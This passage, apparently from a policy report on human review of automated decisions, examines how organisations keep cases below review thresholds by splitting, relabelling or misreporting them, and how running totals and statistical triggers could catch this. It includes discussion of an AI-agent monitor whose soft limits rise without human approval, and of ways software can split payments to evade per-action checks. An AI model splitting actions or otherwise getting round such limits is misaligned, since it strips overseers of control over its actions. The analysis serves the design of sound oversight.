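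Reviewers can also disagree with software without correcting it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. Some received advice from software that used gender and nationality, with a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, while others received advice from software that ignored both. Gaudeul and colleagues reported at a conference that both groups followed the advice equally often, in 55% of cases. Choosing at random would have matched the advice about half the time, so the professionals were not simply deferring to the software. But their departures from the advice did not remove the discrimination.

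Some of the evidence is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which notes written by doctors with a chatbot's help were indistinguishable from those written without it. That suggests the doctors weren't copying its output, but not that they would have caught its mistakes. In another preprint trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received ChatGPT-5.1's advice, some of it deliberately wrong. Half also saw a traffic light that combined three other models' ratings of the advice, along with a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The light would fail whenever the other models made the same mistake, and earlier evidence on correlated errors suggests this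 may happen often.

### Telling a decision from a signature

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made by software alone, as Article 22 does, and their wording lets organisations avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves everything. Another 14, including Canada's directive, emphasise human discretion. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Their criteria broadly match the ICO's, but Green found that none gives a standard for judging whether a particular review is meaningful.

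Cigna's doctors had the authority to pay a claim and the training to judge it, but if the former employees are right, they lacked the patient's file and the time to read it. Time is the easiest of these to check because software can log it, although a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. California requires insurers to make a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims, and a former insurance commissioner there told ProPublica that he could hardly imagine a review of a few seconds complying. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors the EU's own institutions, advises organisations to give reviewers sufficient time but does not specify how many minutes.

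A record of how often reviewers disagree with the software helps, but it is hard to interpret alone. If reviewers overturn 1% of decisions, the software may be right 99% of the time, or the reviewers may be missing most of its errors. An office could find out by slipping in decisions it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch. This would measure *q*, the share of errors caught, which is an assumed value in the earlier formula for a worthwhile check.

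Green would go further and require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that the proposed human oversight works. The agency would publish its evidence and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it. This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that benefits from the software, but it would be slow, and few agencies have such evidence about their existing procedures.

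### When the reviewer is less accurate

The earlier formula also assumed that reviewers only correct mistakes. They make some too. Let *w* be the share of the software's correct decisions that a reviewer wrongly overturns. If all errors do equal harm, review reduces the number of errors only when:

*p* × *q* > (1 − *p*) × *w*

Suppose the software is wrong in 2% of 500 escalated cases, and reviewers correct five of its ten errors. If they also overturn 2% of the 490 correct decisions, they add about ten new errors, leaving about 15 mistakes instead of ten. If the software were wrong in 10% of cases, the same reviewers would cut 50 mistakes to 34. A rule that sends the gravest cases to people can therefore add mistakes if the software is accurate on those cases. Grave cases are often unusual, though, and the software's error rate on them may be well above its average.

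In the 2024 trial, doctors with access to a language model scored 76% on the written cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Written cases favour software, because somebody has already examined the patient and chosen what to write down.

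American judges also often depart from risk scores. Green cites studies showing that they frequently detain defendants whom the software recommends for release, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. But child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors. The value of a human decision depends on the reviewers and the task, so an office needs to measure it in its own work.

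### Whether people should have a right to a human decision

Many governments treat a human decision as something people are owed, however accurate the software is. *The right to human decision* lists endorsements of this right by the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States, among others. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, objects that no jurisdiction has defined it precisely. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he examines the possible justifications for the right, finds each inadequate, and proposes a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. A claimant gains very little from a human decision if the official has only 43 seconds for the case.

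Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reply to the broader argument that people decide so badly that machines must do better. They say it leaves out the special emotional and moral considerations involved in judging people. Green accepts that a general right may be unwise, but holds that decisions that depend on ethics and context need human judgement to be fair to the individual.

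Huq's proposal works best where somebody can establish the right answer. Payslips show whether a woman worked in January, so an office can compare officials with software and use whichever makes fewer mistakes. The proposal is harder to apply to a judge's decision to detain a defendant, because nobody learns what a detained person would have done if released. It also leaves open who chooses what counts as better, and nobody can hold even a very accurate program to account for a choice between two groups' interests. The case for a human decision is therefore strongest for choices between groups' interests and weakest for routine findings of fact, even when a great deal depends on them.

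### Fitting the line to the reviewers

An office with ten reviewers can properly decide 300 cases a day, or 0.6% of the 50,000. It could set its threshold so that about 250 cases a day exceed it, and use the other 50 reviews for cases chosen at random from below the threshold. Over 250 working days that makes 12,500 checks. If 2% of them revealed errors, the office would know the error rate below the threshold to within about a quarter of a percentage point. Without such a sample, it would have no measure of how often those cases are decided wrongly.

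If 5,000 cases a day are serious enough to need a person, the office has to hire reviewers. At the earlier example's £10 a review, this would cost £50,000 a day. If legislators require a human decision without funding it, staff will probably sign off on the AI's decisions without properly reviewing them.

The rule should also cover cases that nobody has time to review. If the software's refusal takes effect anyway, the organisation saves money by employing too few reviewers. If the organisation pays the claim until a person has decided it, as Cigna once paid claims that were too cheap to review, it has a reason to employ enough reviewers. Paying by default costs more when many claims are fraudulent.

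The remaining possibility is to escalate fewer, larger decisions by having people approve a whole programme or a change to it. At Cigna, the key decision was to put the nerve test on the list, which led to an estimated 17,800 refusals a year. A week spent studying the medical evidence for that test would have taken a doctor as long as 150 individual reviews. Patients with an unusual reason for needing the test would still have needed a person to read their file.

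## How organisations stay below a threshold

An organisation can save a lot of money on human review by keeping its cases below the threshold. It can make each case smaller, divide a large decision into several small ones, describe its software as something the rule doesn't cover, or adjust the figures that are compared with the threshold. The evidence on shrinking and dividing cases comes from banks, public purchasing and land use, so it applies to AI only by analogy. New York City, which has regulated hiring software since July 2023, provides direct evidence on the other two methods.

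### Crowding just under the line

When people avoid a threshold by making cases smaller, the cases crowd just below it. Economists call this bunching. To measure it, they count the cases in narrow bands on both sides of the threshold and fit a smooth curve to the bands further away. They use the curve to estimate how many cases each nearby band would have held without the threshold, then compare that estimate with the actual count.

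Suppose a government lets officials choose a supplier without open competition when a contract is worth less than £100,000. One year's contracts might look like this:

| Contract value | Expected contracts | Actual contracts |
|---|---|---|
| £80,000–£90,000 | 450 | 448 |
| £90,000–£100,000 | 405 | 565 |
| £100,000–£110,000 | 365 | 230 |
| £110,000–£120,000 | 330 | 305 |
| £120,000–£130,000 | 297 | 299 |

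Officials signed 160 more contracts than expected just under the limit, an excess of about 40%, and 160 fewer than expected in the two bands above it. Because these numbers match, officials probably lowered the value of about 160 contracts rather than cancelling them or splitting them into much smaller ones.

The method assumes that the counts would have followed a smooth curve without the threshold. This may be wrong, because £100,000 is a round number and officials might favour budgets just below it anyway. Researchers can check whether budgets already clustered there before the threshold existed. Even so, they can estimate only how many cases moved below the threshold, not which ones, so bunching can't prove that a particular official did anything wrong.

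Under the Community Reinvestment Act, American regulators assess how well banks serve the communities where they take deposits. A reform in the 1990s imposed heavier requirements on banks with more than $250 million in assets. A study described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategically Staying Small* (2022) found significant bunching at $250 million from 1996 to 2004, but none from 1986 to 1993. A bank that slows its growth gives up profit, so these banks must have expected compliance to cost them more.

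Banks behave similarly around a higher threshold. Once a bank's assets exceed $10 billion, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 subjects it to annual stress tests, examinations by the federal consumer finance regulator and a cap on the fees it earns from card payments (Liberty Street Economics, *Fear of $10 Billion*, 2016). *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) reports that banks just below the Act's thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly than other banks.

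The number of organisations crowded just below a threshold can also be used to estimate what compliance costs. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) uses this bunching to estimate how much banks would give up to avoid Dodd-Frank's rules. The costs were substantial, but much lower than banks reported. An earlier presentation of the study (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) put the cost for a bank with $50 billion in assets at 0.52% of annual profits, or $4.16 million, enough to hire 52 compliance officers. A regulator who hears that human review would be ruinously expensive could compare that claim with a similar estimate.

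Evidence from public purchasing suggests that avoiding a threshold can raise prices. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) examines a reform that let public bodies preselect possible contractors below new value limits. Contracts began to cluster just under the limits in construction and services, and to a lesser degree in goods. Goods often have a market price, which may leave officials less room to choose an estimate below the limit.

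Tas (2019), in *Bunching below thresholds to manipulate public procurement*, tested individual authorities in EU data and found that 10–13% of them had probably kept their cost estimates just below the thresholds. Those authorities were much less likely to use competitive procedures, and they paid 18–28% more on average for contracts below the threshold. They may also be worse at buying in other ways, so keeping estimates low may not explain the whole price difference.

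Lowering the expected consequences to stay below a threshold is not always evasion. A commander who changes the weapon so that he expects 29 civilian deaths instead of 35 avoids the defense secretary's review, but he may also save six lives. The problem arises when only the estimate falls, as when an official values a contract at £99,000 and later pays £130,000 for the work.

An office could apply the bunching test to its own software. If staff must approve payments above £1,000, finding more payments than expected between £950 and £1,000 would be worth investigating. The test works only where a person or an AI agent can influence the amount, so it would not apply to software that calculates payments from a fixed formula.

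### Dividing a large decision

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Someone with $27,000 in cash could try to avoid a report by depositing $9,000 on each of three days. Splitting deposits to avoid a report is a federal crime, even if the money was honestly earned. A café that takes $9,000 in cash every few days makes the same deposits innocently, so the amounts alone don't show who has broken the law.

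Software makes splitting easier. A person who divides a deposit has to go to the bank several times, but a payments program can turn one £1 million transfer into 1,001 transfers of just under £1,000 with almost no extra effort. If a company requires approval only for single payments above £1,000, nobody would have to approve any of them.

Organisations can also divide an activity among several legal entities. Dodd-Frank's cap on card fees does not apply to banks with less than $10 billion in assets, so financial technology companies offer their cards through small partner banks. The International Center for Law & Economics' *TLDR Financial Threshholds* (2026) notes that this works as long as no partner exceeds $10 billion. The think tank, which criticises such thresholds, considers this unequal treatment of identical activity. A company that supplied decision software to 100 small lenders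 could similarly affect more people than a large bank, even if each lender's own programme stayed below the limit.

The clearest court ruling on splitting projects to stay below a threshold is *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999). EU law required governments to assess projects likely to have significant effects on the environment before approving them. Ireland set the minimum size for assessment at 50 hectares for extracting peat, 70 for planting forest on new land and 100 for converting land to another use. The European Commission sued, and the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland.

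Ireland's forestry rule already prevented the simplest kind of splitting, because it added up adjacent land that one applicant had planted within three years. But it didn't add up planting by different developers. In theory, several developers could each have planted less than 70 hectares and together covered a whole proposed conservation area with trees, without anyone assessing the damage.

Land clearance in the Burren, a limestone landscape in the west of Ireland, showed the same weakness in the rule on land conversion. A 1996 survey found 59 newly cleared sites there, totalling 256 hectares. The average site was a little over four hectares, far below a 100-hectare threshold. Ireland objected that the cleared land was tiny compared with the Burren's 30,000 hectares. The Court still found that the clearances together were likely to have significant effects, because they had destroyed limestone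 pavement, vegetation and archaeological remains.

Ireland also argued that the Commission had not proved that anyone had abused the thresholds. The Court held that the Commission didn't need to, because the defect was in the wording of the law. A government that sets a size threshold must also ensure that people can't defeat its purpose by splitting projects. On this view, an authority that sets a consequence threshold should check what the rule lets through, even if it finds no one with a bad motive.

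### Describing the tool as something else

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an employer that uses certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have them independently audited every year for race and sex bias, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates that it uses them. The law doesn't require a human decision, but it depends on a distinction between software that decides and software that only helps, similar to the ones in Article 22 and the EU AI Act.

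New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city considers a tool to do this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion.

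Suppose two employers buy the same software to score applicants. The first gives the score 34% of the weight, and the interview and the applicant's experience 33% each, so the law applies. The second gives the interview 34%, and the score and experience 33% each, so the law doesn't apply unless the employer uses the score to overrule another conclusion. Applicants to both employers face nearly the same process, and an outsider can't see the weights.

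For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 for signs of compliance with the law, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Their searches and a follow-up survey found 18 employers with published audits and 13 with notices for candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit.

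The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some were probably right. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered, and another had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city.

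The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent the rest of the job market. But audits were similarly scarce in a broader search. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every published audit they could find up to November 2024 and found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report estimated that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may do nothing the law covers, so the gap does not show how many companies evade the law.

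The strongest evidence of deliberate avoidance comes from audit providers. Several told Wright and colleagues in interviews that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then decided not to publish them. Employers have a reason not to publish, because an audit that shows bias could help an applicant or a federal regulator sue. A lawsuit could cost much more than the fine for not publishing, which is at most $1,500 a day, or about $547,500 a year, for each violation.

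New York State's auditors reviewed how New York City enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the system ineffective. The city had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three quarters of the state auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

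The city had selected those 32 companies because they had published audits, so its checks could find mistakes by employers that accepted the law applied to them, but could not find employers that had wrongly decided it didn't. The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt ten of their 13 recommendations in full, but refused to investigate why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints.

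New York City has a similar problem with its own software. It relies on its agencies to declare which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city said its March 2026 report listed a record number of tools, but agencies may have been using more tools, reporting them better, or both.

### Changing the numbers

An organisation can also change the measurement without changing its software or its decisions. A Canadian department can earn enough mitigation points to lower its impact level, and a platform can choose which visitors to count as users. A less obvious method, seen in New York's audits, is to leave cases out.

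These audits mainly report the impact ratio, the same comparison of selection rates that researchers made with the pymetrics records. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but an employer whose ratio falls below four-fifths may attract scrutiny from federal regulators.

Suppose 1,000 men apply for a job and the software selects 500 of them, or 50%. It selects 410 of the 1,000 women who state their sex, or 41%, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.82. Another 200 women leave the question blank, and the software selects 40 of them. In total it selects 450 of 1,200 women, or 37.5%, and the ratio falls to 0.75. The auditor cannot calculate this lower ratio because those 200 women don't state their sex.

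Gerchick and colleagues found that most audits reported ratios that did not suggest a violation, but that the true ratios could often be below 0.8 when missing demographic data is taken into account. This doesn't show that employers left the data out on purpose, since applicants often prefer not to answer demographic questions. The true ratios could also be higher than the reported ones.

The city's rules let auditors leave out racial groups that make up less than 2% of the data, because ratios based on a few people are unreliable. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, this removed 20% of the ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means nobody compares the results for those groups with 0.8.

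Of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues counted, only nine were below 0.8. If employers had been adjusting their software just enough to pass, there would probably be an unusual number of ratios slightly above 0.8. Withholding bad audits would instead leave few ratios below 0.8 and no unusual number slightly above it. The two kinds of avoidance need different checks, because inspecting published audits more closely would not help with the withheld ones.

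### Growing past the line by accident

Some organisations cross a threshold without taking the decision that the threshold was supposed to catch. At Clonfinane, a bog in County Tipperary, a company began extracting peat in 1994. The site was then smaller than 50 hectares, so it needed no environmental assessment. When somebody asked in 1996 whether it needed one, the extraction already covered more than 50 hectares, and the damage that an assessment was supposed to prevent had begun. The court judgment doesn't establish whether the company had planned this from the start.

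Automated systems can grow in the same way. Suppose a benefits office starts a pilot in which software suspends 200 payments a month. The software works well, so managers add a few more groups of claimants each month, and the number of suspensions grows by 5% a month. After four years the software suspends about 2,080 payments a month, about ten times as many as at the start. If the rules require new approval only when a change enlarges the programme by at least 10%, nobody has to approve the expansion.

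Officials planned Robodebt's expansion and ministers approved it, so it was not a case of drift. HMRC staff came closer to drift when they dropped a check from the Child Benefit exercise, because the decision never reached anyone senior.

The bunching test can't detect drift, because a growing programme doesn't stop below the threshold. Penalties don't help much when nobody meant to avoid it. Deliberate avoidance is harder to prove but easier to deter, since the organisation knows where the threshold is and chooses to stay below it.

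Inflation can also lower a threshold's real value, even if nobody changes their behaviour. At 3% a year, a £1,000 limit is worth about £744 in today's money after ten years, so staff have to review cases that used to be too small. Dodd-Frank's $10 billion threshold isn't adjusted for inflation. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, it now covers about 130 institutions, up from about 80 when Congress passed the law.

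### When a bright line is worth its evasion

When a threshold is precise, people can see how to stay below it. One response is to use a vaguer standard, such as "significant effect". Kaplow argued in 1992 that a rule usually takes more work to write, because someone has to settle its content in advance, while a standard takes more work to apply. People who want to obey can also learn more easily what a rule requires than what a standard does, so they are more likely to follow the rule.

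Suppose a regulator spends £500,000 researching a precise threshold that costs £1 to apply to each case. A standard costs £50,000 to write and £20 to judge each case. The threshold becomes cheaper overall after about 23,700 cases. A programme with 50,000 cases a day would reach that point in half a day and would then save £950,000 a day by using the threshold. The standard would be worthwhile only if evasion of the threshold caused at least that much extra harm a day.

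Bright lines also limit who can evade them by shrinking. A bank with $10.2 billion in assets may find it worthwhile to sell a few loans to get below a $10 billion threshold, but a bank with $50 billion would have to give up most of its business. So the cases that escape are mostly close to the line, and have the smallest consequences of those the rule was meant to cover. This advantage disappears if organisations can easily split a large case into small ones, as they often can with software. A bright line is therefore much weaker when it applies to each payment than when it applies to a programme's total.

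A vague standard is easiest to evade when the organisation applies it to itself and nobody checks the result. An employer of any size in New York City can avoid Local Law 144 by concluding that its hiring software doesn't substantially assist its decisions. It doesn't have to shrink its business or give up the software. Avoidance in New York isn't directly comparable with the 10–13% of European authorities that probably manipulate their estimates, because an unknown share of New York's employers really are outside the law.

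Standards work better for decisions that are rare, large and different from one another, if someone outside the organisation judges them. A benefits agency might change its payment formula once a year. A few thousand pounds spent deciding whether that change is significant would be small compared with its effect on millions of people, and an independent official would not accept a label just because it suited the agency.

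A middle course is to set different thresholds for different kinds of case. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how detailed a law is from when officials decide what it requires. A rule can be more detailed and still tell people in advance where they stand. The Court in the Irish case similarly said that Ireland could have set different size limits for different kinds of project and location. A small forest on a rare bog can do more damage than a large one on ordinary farmland. A benefits office could likewise set a lower limit for claimants without savings, though it would need to know who they are.

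Evading a threshold of any kind does harm only if the procedure above it is worth having. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2019) finds that American federal contracts also cluster at a threshold, but that those given more scrutiny turn out worse. The extra rules also distort the value of some contracts and discourage officials from making other purchases. The higher prices Tas found point the other way, perhaps because European and American procedures differ. At an insurer whose doctors spend 1.2 seconds on each refusal, a claim that falls below the threshold may not lose much by missing their review.

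## Rules that count related decisions together

An organisation can get under a threshold by splitting a decision, but only if nobody adds the parts back together. Lawmakers can make someone add them up by treating linked cases as one, requiring a running total, or forcing a pause when results turn bad. They can also ban evasion in general terms and have small cases checked at random.

### What counts as one case

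A linking rule must specify whose cases to add together, which ones, and over what period. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires an American bank to apply the $10,000 limit for reporting cash transactions to the total cash that one person pays in, or takes out, during one business day. Money deposited at night or over a weekend counts towards the next business day. All of a bank's domestic branches count as one institution, according to eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, the online edition of the same rules.

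The bank has to add transactions together only if it knows that they belong together. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, answered a question about a customer who gave cash to two agents of one money-transfer company on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other's transaction, but the company knew about both. A rule based on knowledge favours institutions that don't investigate, as does Canada's practice of giving unknown answers the lowest score. The casino rule, in CustomsMobile's *§ 1021.313*, is stricter because it assumes that a casino knows whatever its employees know, including what they learn from its records. An organisation that decides cases with software usually has a log of every decision, so lawmakers could reasonably assume that it knows what the log contains.

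EU merger control counts deals together over a longer period. Officials examine mergers between companies whose turnover exceeds set amounts, so a buyer might try to avoid review by acquiring a rival in pieces. Global Legal Post's *European Union* explains that deals between the same two parties within two years count as one when officials calculate turnover. Officials need only names and dates to apply this rule. They can also treat several deals as one merger if none would go ahead without the others and, according to a court ruling reported by the law firm Willkie, all give control to the same company.

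Environmental law goes further by counting unrelated people's projects together. Ireland's forestry rule combined only one applicant's planting, so it missed the combined effect of planting by different applicants. EU law now requires officials deciding whether a project needs an assessment to consider its effects together with those of other existing and approved projects. This closes the gap but can seem unfair to the last applicant, whose small project may need an assessment because of neighbours' projects.

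It is hard to measure how well any of these rules works, because a split that avoids the rule leaves no record to count, but their gaps are easier to see. The one-day rule does not cover someone who deposits $9,000 on each of three days, and the two-year rule does not cover a company that buys ten small firms from ten owners.

The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act contain a rule that links systems whose joint outputs influence a decision about one individual, but the rule does not add up decisions about different people. A rule that did might combine all decisions that companies under common ownership make with the same system for the same purpose within a year. Companies could still evade it by buying a second system or giving half of the decisions a different purpose.

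### A running total for each programme

A linking rule determines which decisions belong to a programme, and a running total adds up their expected harm as the software makes them. A workable procedure could have five steps:

1. The organisation registers the programme and includes every subsidiary and contractor that takes part.
2. If it forecasts more than £100,000 of expected harm in any 90 days, a panel with authority over the programme decides whether it may start.
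3. Before each decision, the software adds the decision's expected harm to the total for the past 90 days.
4. If the total would exceed £100,000, the software holds that decision and all later ones.
5. The panel stops the programme, changes it, or lets it continue up to a new limit.

Suppose a company's software is about to pay a supplier £10 million. The payment has a 2% chance of being a mistake, and the company could not recover the money. The expected harm is £200,000, so the panel has to decide. If the software instead splits the sum into 10,000 payments of £1,000, each has an expected harm of £20 and none exceeds a £1,000 approval limit. But the running total of expected harm reaches £100,000 after 5,000 payments, and the software holds the next one.

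By then the company has paid out £5 million, so the running total has limited the loss without preventing it. Only the forecast could have stopped the first payment, and only if the company had reported its plan honestly. Other ways of splitting the sum work better for the company:

| How the company makes the 10,000 payments | Result under the 90-day limit |
|---|---|
| All in one week | Stops after 5,000 |
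| 50 a day for 200 days | Never stops, because no 90 days contain more than £90,000 of expected harm |
| 1,000 from each of ten subsidiaries | Never stops, unless the subsidiaries count as one programme |
| All in one week, with the chance of error entered as 1% | Never stops, because the total does not exceed £100,000 |

A second limit of £150,000 over a year would stop the slow version after 7,500 payments. The false error rate is harder to deal with. An authority could require organisations to use the top of the range that a random sample supports. For the energy company, that range was 1.1% to 2.9%, so each payment would add £29 to the total and the software would stop after 3,448 payments. Organisations would have a reason to measure their errors, because checking more cases could let them use a lower figure and take more decisions before reaching the limit.

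The procedure also needs a monetary value for each kind of harm. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes default values for losses from different types of AI agent actions. It checks their scale against 31 public incidents, which range from an $812 award over bad advice from Air Canada's chatbot to a $460 million trading loss. Those incidents indicate how large losses can be, but not how often they happen.

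### A total that nobody enforced

The trading loss happened at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker. Since 2011, brokers with direct access to the stock market have needed controls that block orders once the firm's total exposure exceeds pre-set limits, so Knight was supposed to keep a running total. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US stock market regulator, describes what went wrong on 1 August 2012.

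Knight's order software contained an old function that sent orders until a counter showed it had bought or sold the shares a customer wanted. In 2005, when Knight no longer used the function, it moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the function. Seven years later, a technician left new software off one of eight servers. That server ran the old function without its counter and kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades.

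Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not linked the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, over 3,000 times the limit. A running total for automated decisions would fail in the same way if it only appeared on a dashboard.

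Some proposals for AI agents do use accumulated totals to stop or pause actions. In *RATION* (2026), a separate program checks every action an agent proposes, both individually and against accumulated totals, and blocks any that break an explicit rule. When the agent crosses one of a softer set of thresholds on its behaviour, the program holds the action, asks the agent to reconsider and raises that threshold by half. After six such interruptions the threshold is over 11 times its original level, and nobody has had to approve the increase. This avoids constant interruptions, but it would defeat the purpose of a consequence threshold, which only a person should be able to raise.

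*Recursive Governance* (2026) scores an agent partly by the tools registered for it, but does not count how often the agent uses them. Two otherwise identical agents would therefore get the same score even if one made 10 payments a year and the other made 10 million.

Checking each action can be cheap. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) puts the cost of auditing one action by a company's AI agent at $0.0028, or $140 a day for 50,000 actions, with a typical delay of 0.43 seconds. But those audits examined recorded actions and did not block a live agent. The bigger burden is the panel's time and the harm done by holding legitimate decisions while it meets. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests also setting a limit on reviewers' workload, and pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers when the queue exceeds it.

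### Pausing when results turn bad

Outcome triggers are based on what has happened, so they don't depend on an organisation's estimates. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which insures mortgages, checks every quarter how many of each lender's loans from the past 24 months have defaulted or led to a claim. HUD may withdraw a lender's authority to approve insured loans in an area if the lender's rate of such loans is more than twice the local rate and above the national rate (HUD, 2024). It used this power against the lender EPM in September 2025, according to National Mortgage Professional's *HUD Curbs EPM’s FHA Underwriting In Four Jurisdictions* (2025). EPM could apply to regain its authority after six months with an independent analysis and proof that it had carried out a plan to correct the problems.

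In the two years to September 2009, 382 lender branches exceeded the trigger and HUD terminated 162 of them, according to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of HUD's Credit Watch Termination Initiative* (2010). But in one quarter HUD automatically dropped from consideration about 3,000 branches whose rates were more than twice the local rate, most of which had fewer than ten defaults and claims. Rates based on so few cases are unreliable, but dropping these branches means a lender could avoid the trigger by spreading its bad loans over many small branches. One lender closed a branch that was approaching the trigger and opened another in the same area. The auditors found no wider pattern of manipulation.

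Comparing each lender with its neighbours can also miss a problem they share. If most lenders in an area relied on the same faulty model, their default rates would rise together, and perhaps none would reach twice the average. A trigger for automated decisions therefore needs a fixed default-rate threshold as well as a comparison.

Some American colleges have found a way to delay student loan defaults until they no longer count against the college. ThinkAdvisor's *Student Loan Default Rates Are Unreliable* (2018) explains that a college risks losing federal student aid if 30% or more of its borrowers default in three consecutive years, or over 40% in a single year. Only defaults in the first three years of repayment count. *Federal Student Loans* (2018), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that some colleges had hired consultants who encouraged borrowers to postpone their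 payments. Someone with a $30,000 loan who did so for three years would pay $6,742 more in interest. Borrowers who postponed for a long time defaulted more often in the fourth year, when the college was no longer accountable. As of February 2026, Congress had not changed the rule.

A benefits office could similarly reduce successful appeals by making itself hard to contact, as the department behind Robodebt did. Random checks are a safer basis for a trigger because they don't depend on anyone complaining.

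### How many false alarms to accept

Even a well-run programme has bad weeks, so a trigger needs a statistical test. Hospitals use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which is a score that rises with each bad outcome and falls slightly with each good one. *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, gives a version that never falls below zero, so a long good spell cannot hide a later decline:

*new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + m)*

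The value of *m* is ln[*R* / (1 − *p* + *Rp*)] after a bad outcome and ln[1 / (1 − *p* + *Rp*)] after a good one, where *p* is the expected chance of a bad outcome and *R* is the odds ratio the test should detect.

Suppose an office checks 50 random decisions a day, expects 2% of them to be wrong and wants to know if the odds of an error double. Each wrong decision adds 0.673 to a score and each correct one subtracts 0.020. The office pauses the programme when the score reaches 5. If the error rate rises to 4%, the pause comes after about 630 checks, or 13 working days. If the rate stays at 2%, chance will still trigger a pause about once in 24,000 checks by a standard approximation, or nearly two years. A regulator that watched 100 such programmes would get about one false alarm a week.

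Raising the limit from 5 to 7 would reduce false alarms to about one every 15 years for each programme, but detection would take 18 working days instead of 13. The reduction seems worth the extra five days, unless each wrong decision does grave harm.

Imperial College London has run similar tests on hospital deaths in England since 2007. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, counted 255 alerts between January 2011 and November 2013. The system covered 122 types of diagnosis or procedure at about 135 hospital trusts. Each type at each trust had a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm a year, so about 49 of the alerts (19%) could have been due to chance. The risk of death fell by 61% on average in the nine months after an alert, but some of that fall could have happened anyway, since unusually bad periods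 tend to be followed by more normal ones. One early alert was critical in starting the investigation that exposed severe failings at Stafford Hospital.

An alert is a reason to investigate, starting with whether the data are correct, as *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* advises. A pause during the investigation should apply only to the decisions that may be doing harm. When an alert is false, pausing benefit suspensions costs a benefits office some overpayments, but pausing payments leaves claimants without money.

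Complaints can reveal who is being harmed. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) test whether a group makes up a much larger share of complaints than of the people a system affects. They applied the test to American reports of myocarditis, a heart inflammation, after COVID-19 vaccination. One version, which kept the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group to at most 10%, would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 by 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. But the result depends on how readily each group complains. If a group's share of complaints is 1.75 times its share of the population, and it complains at most 25% more readily than average, it suffers at least 1.4 times the average rate of harm. A group that rarely complains may never be flagged, and an organised campaign could trigger the test without any extra harm.

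### Bans on evasion and random checks

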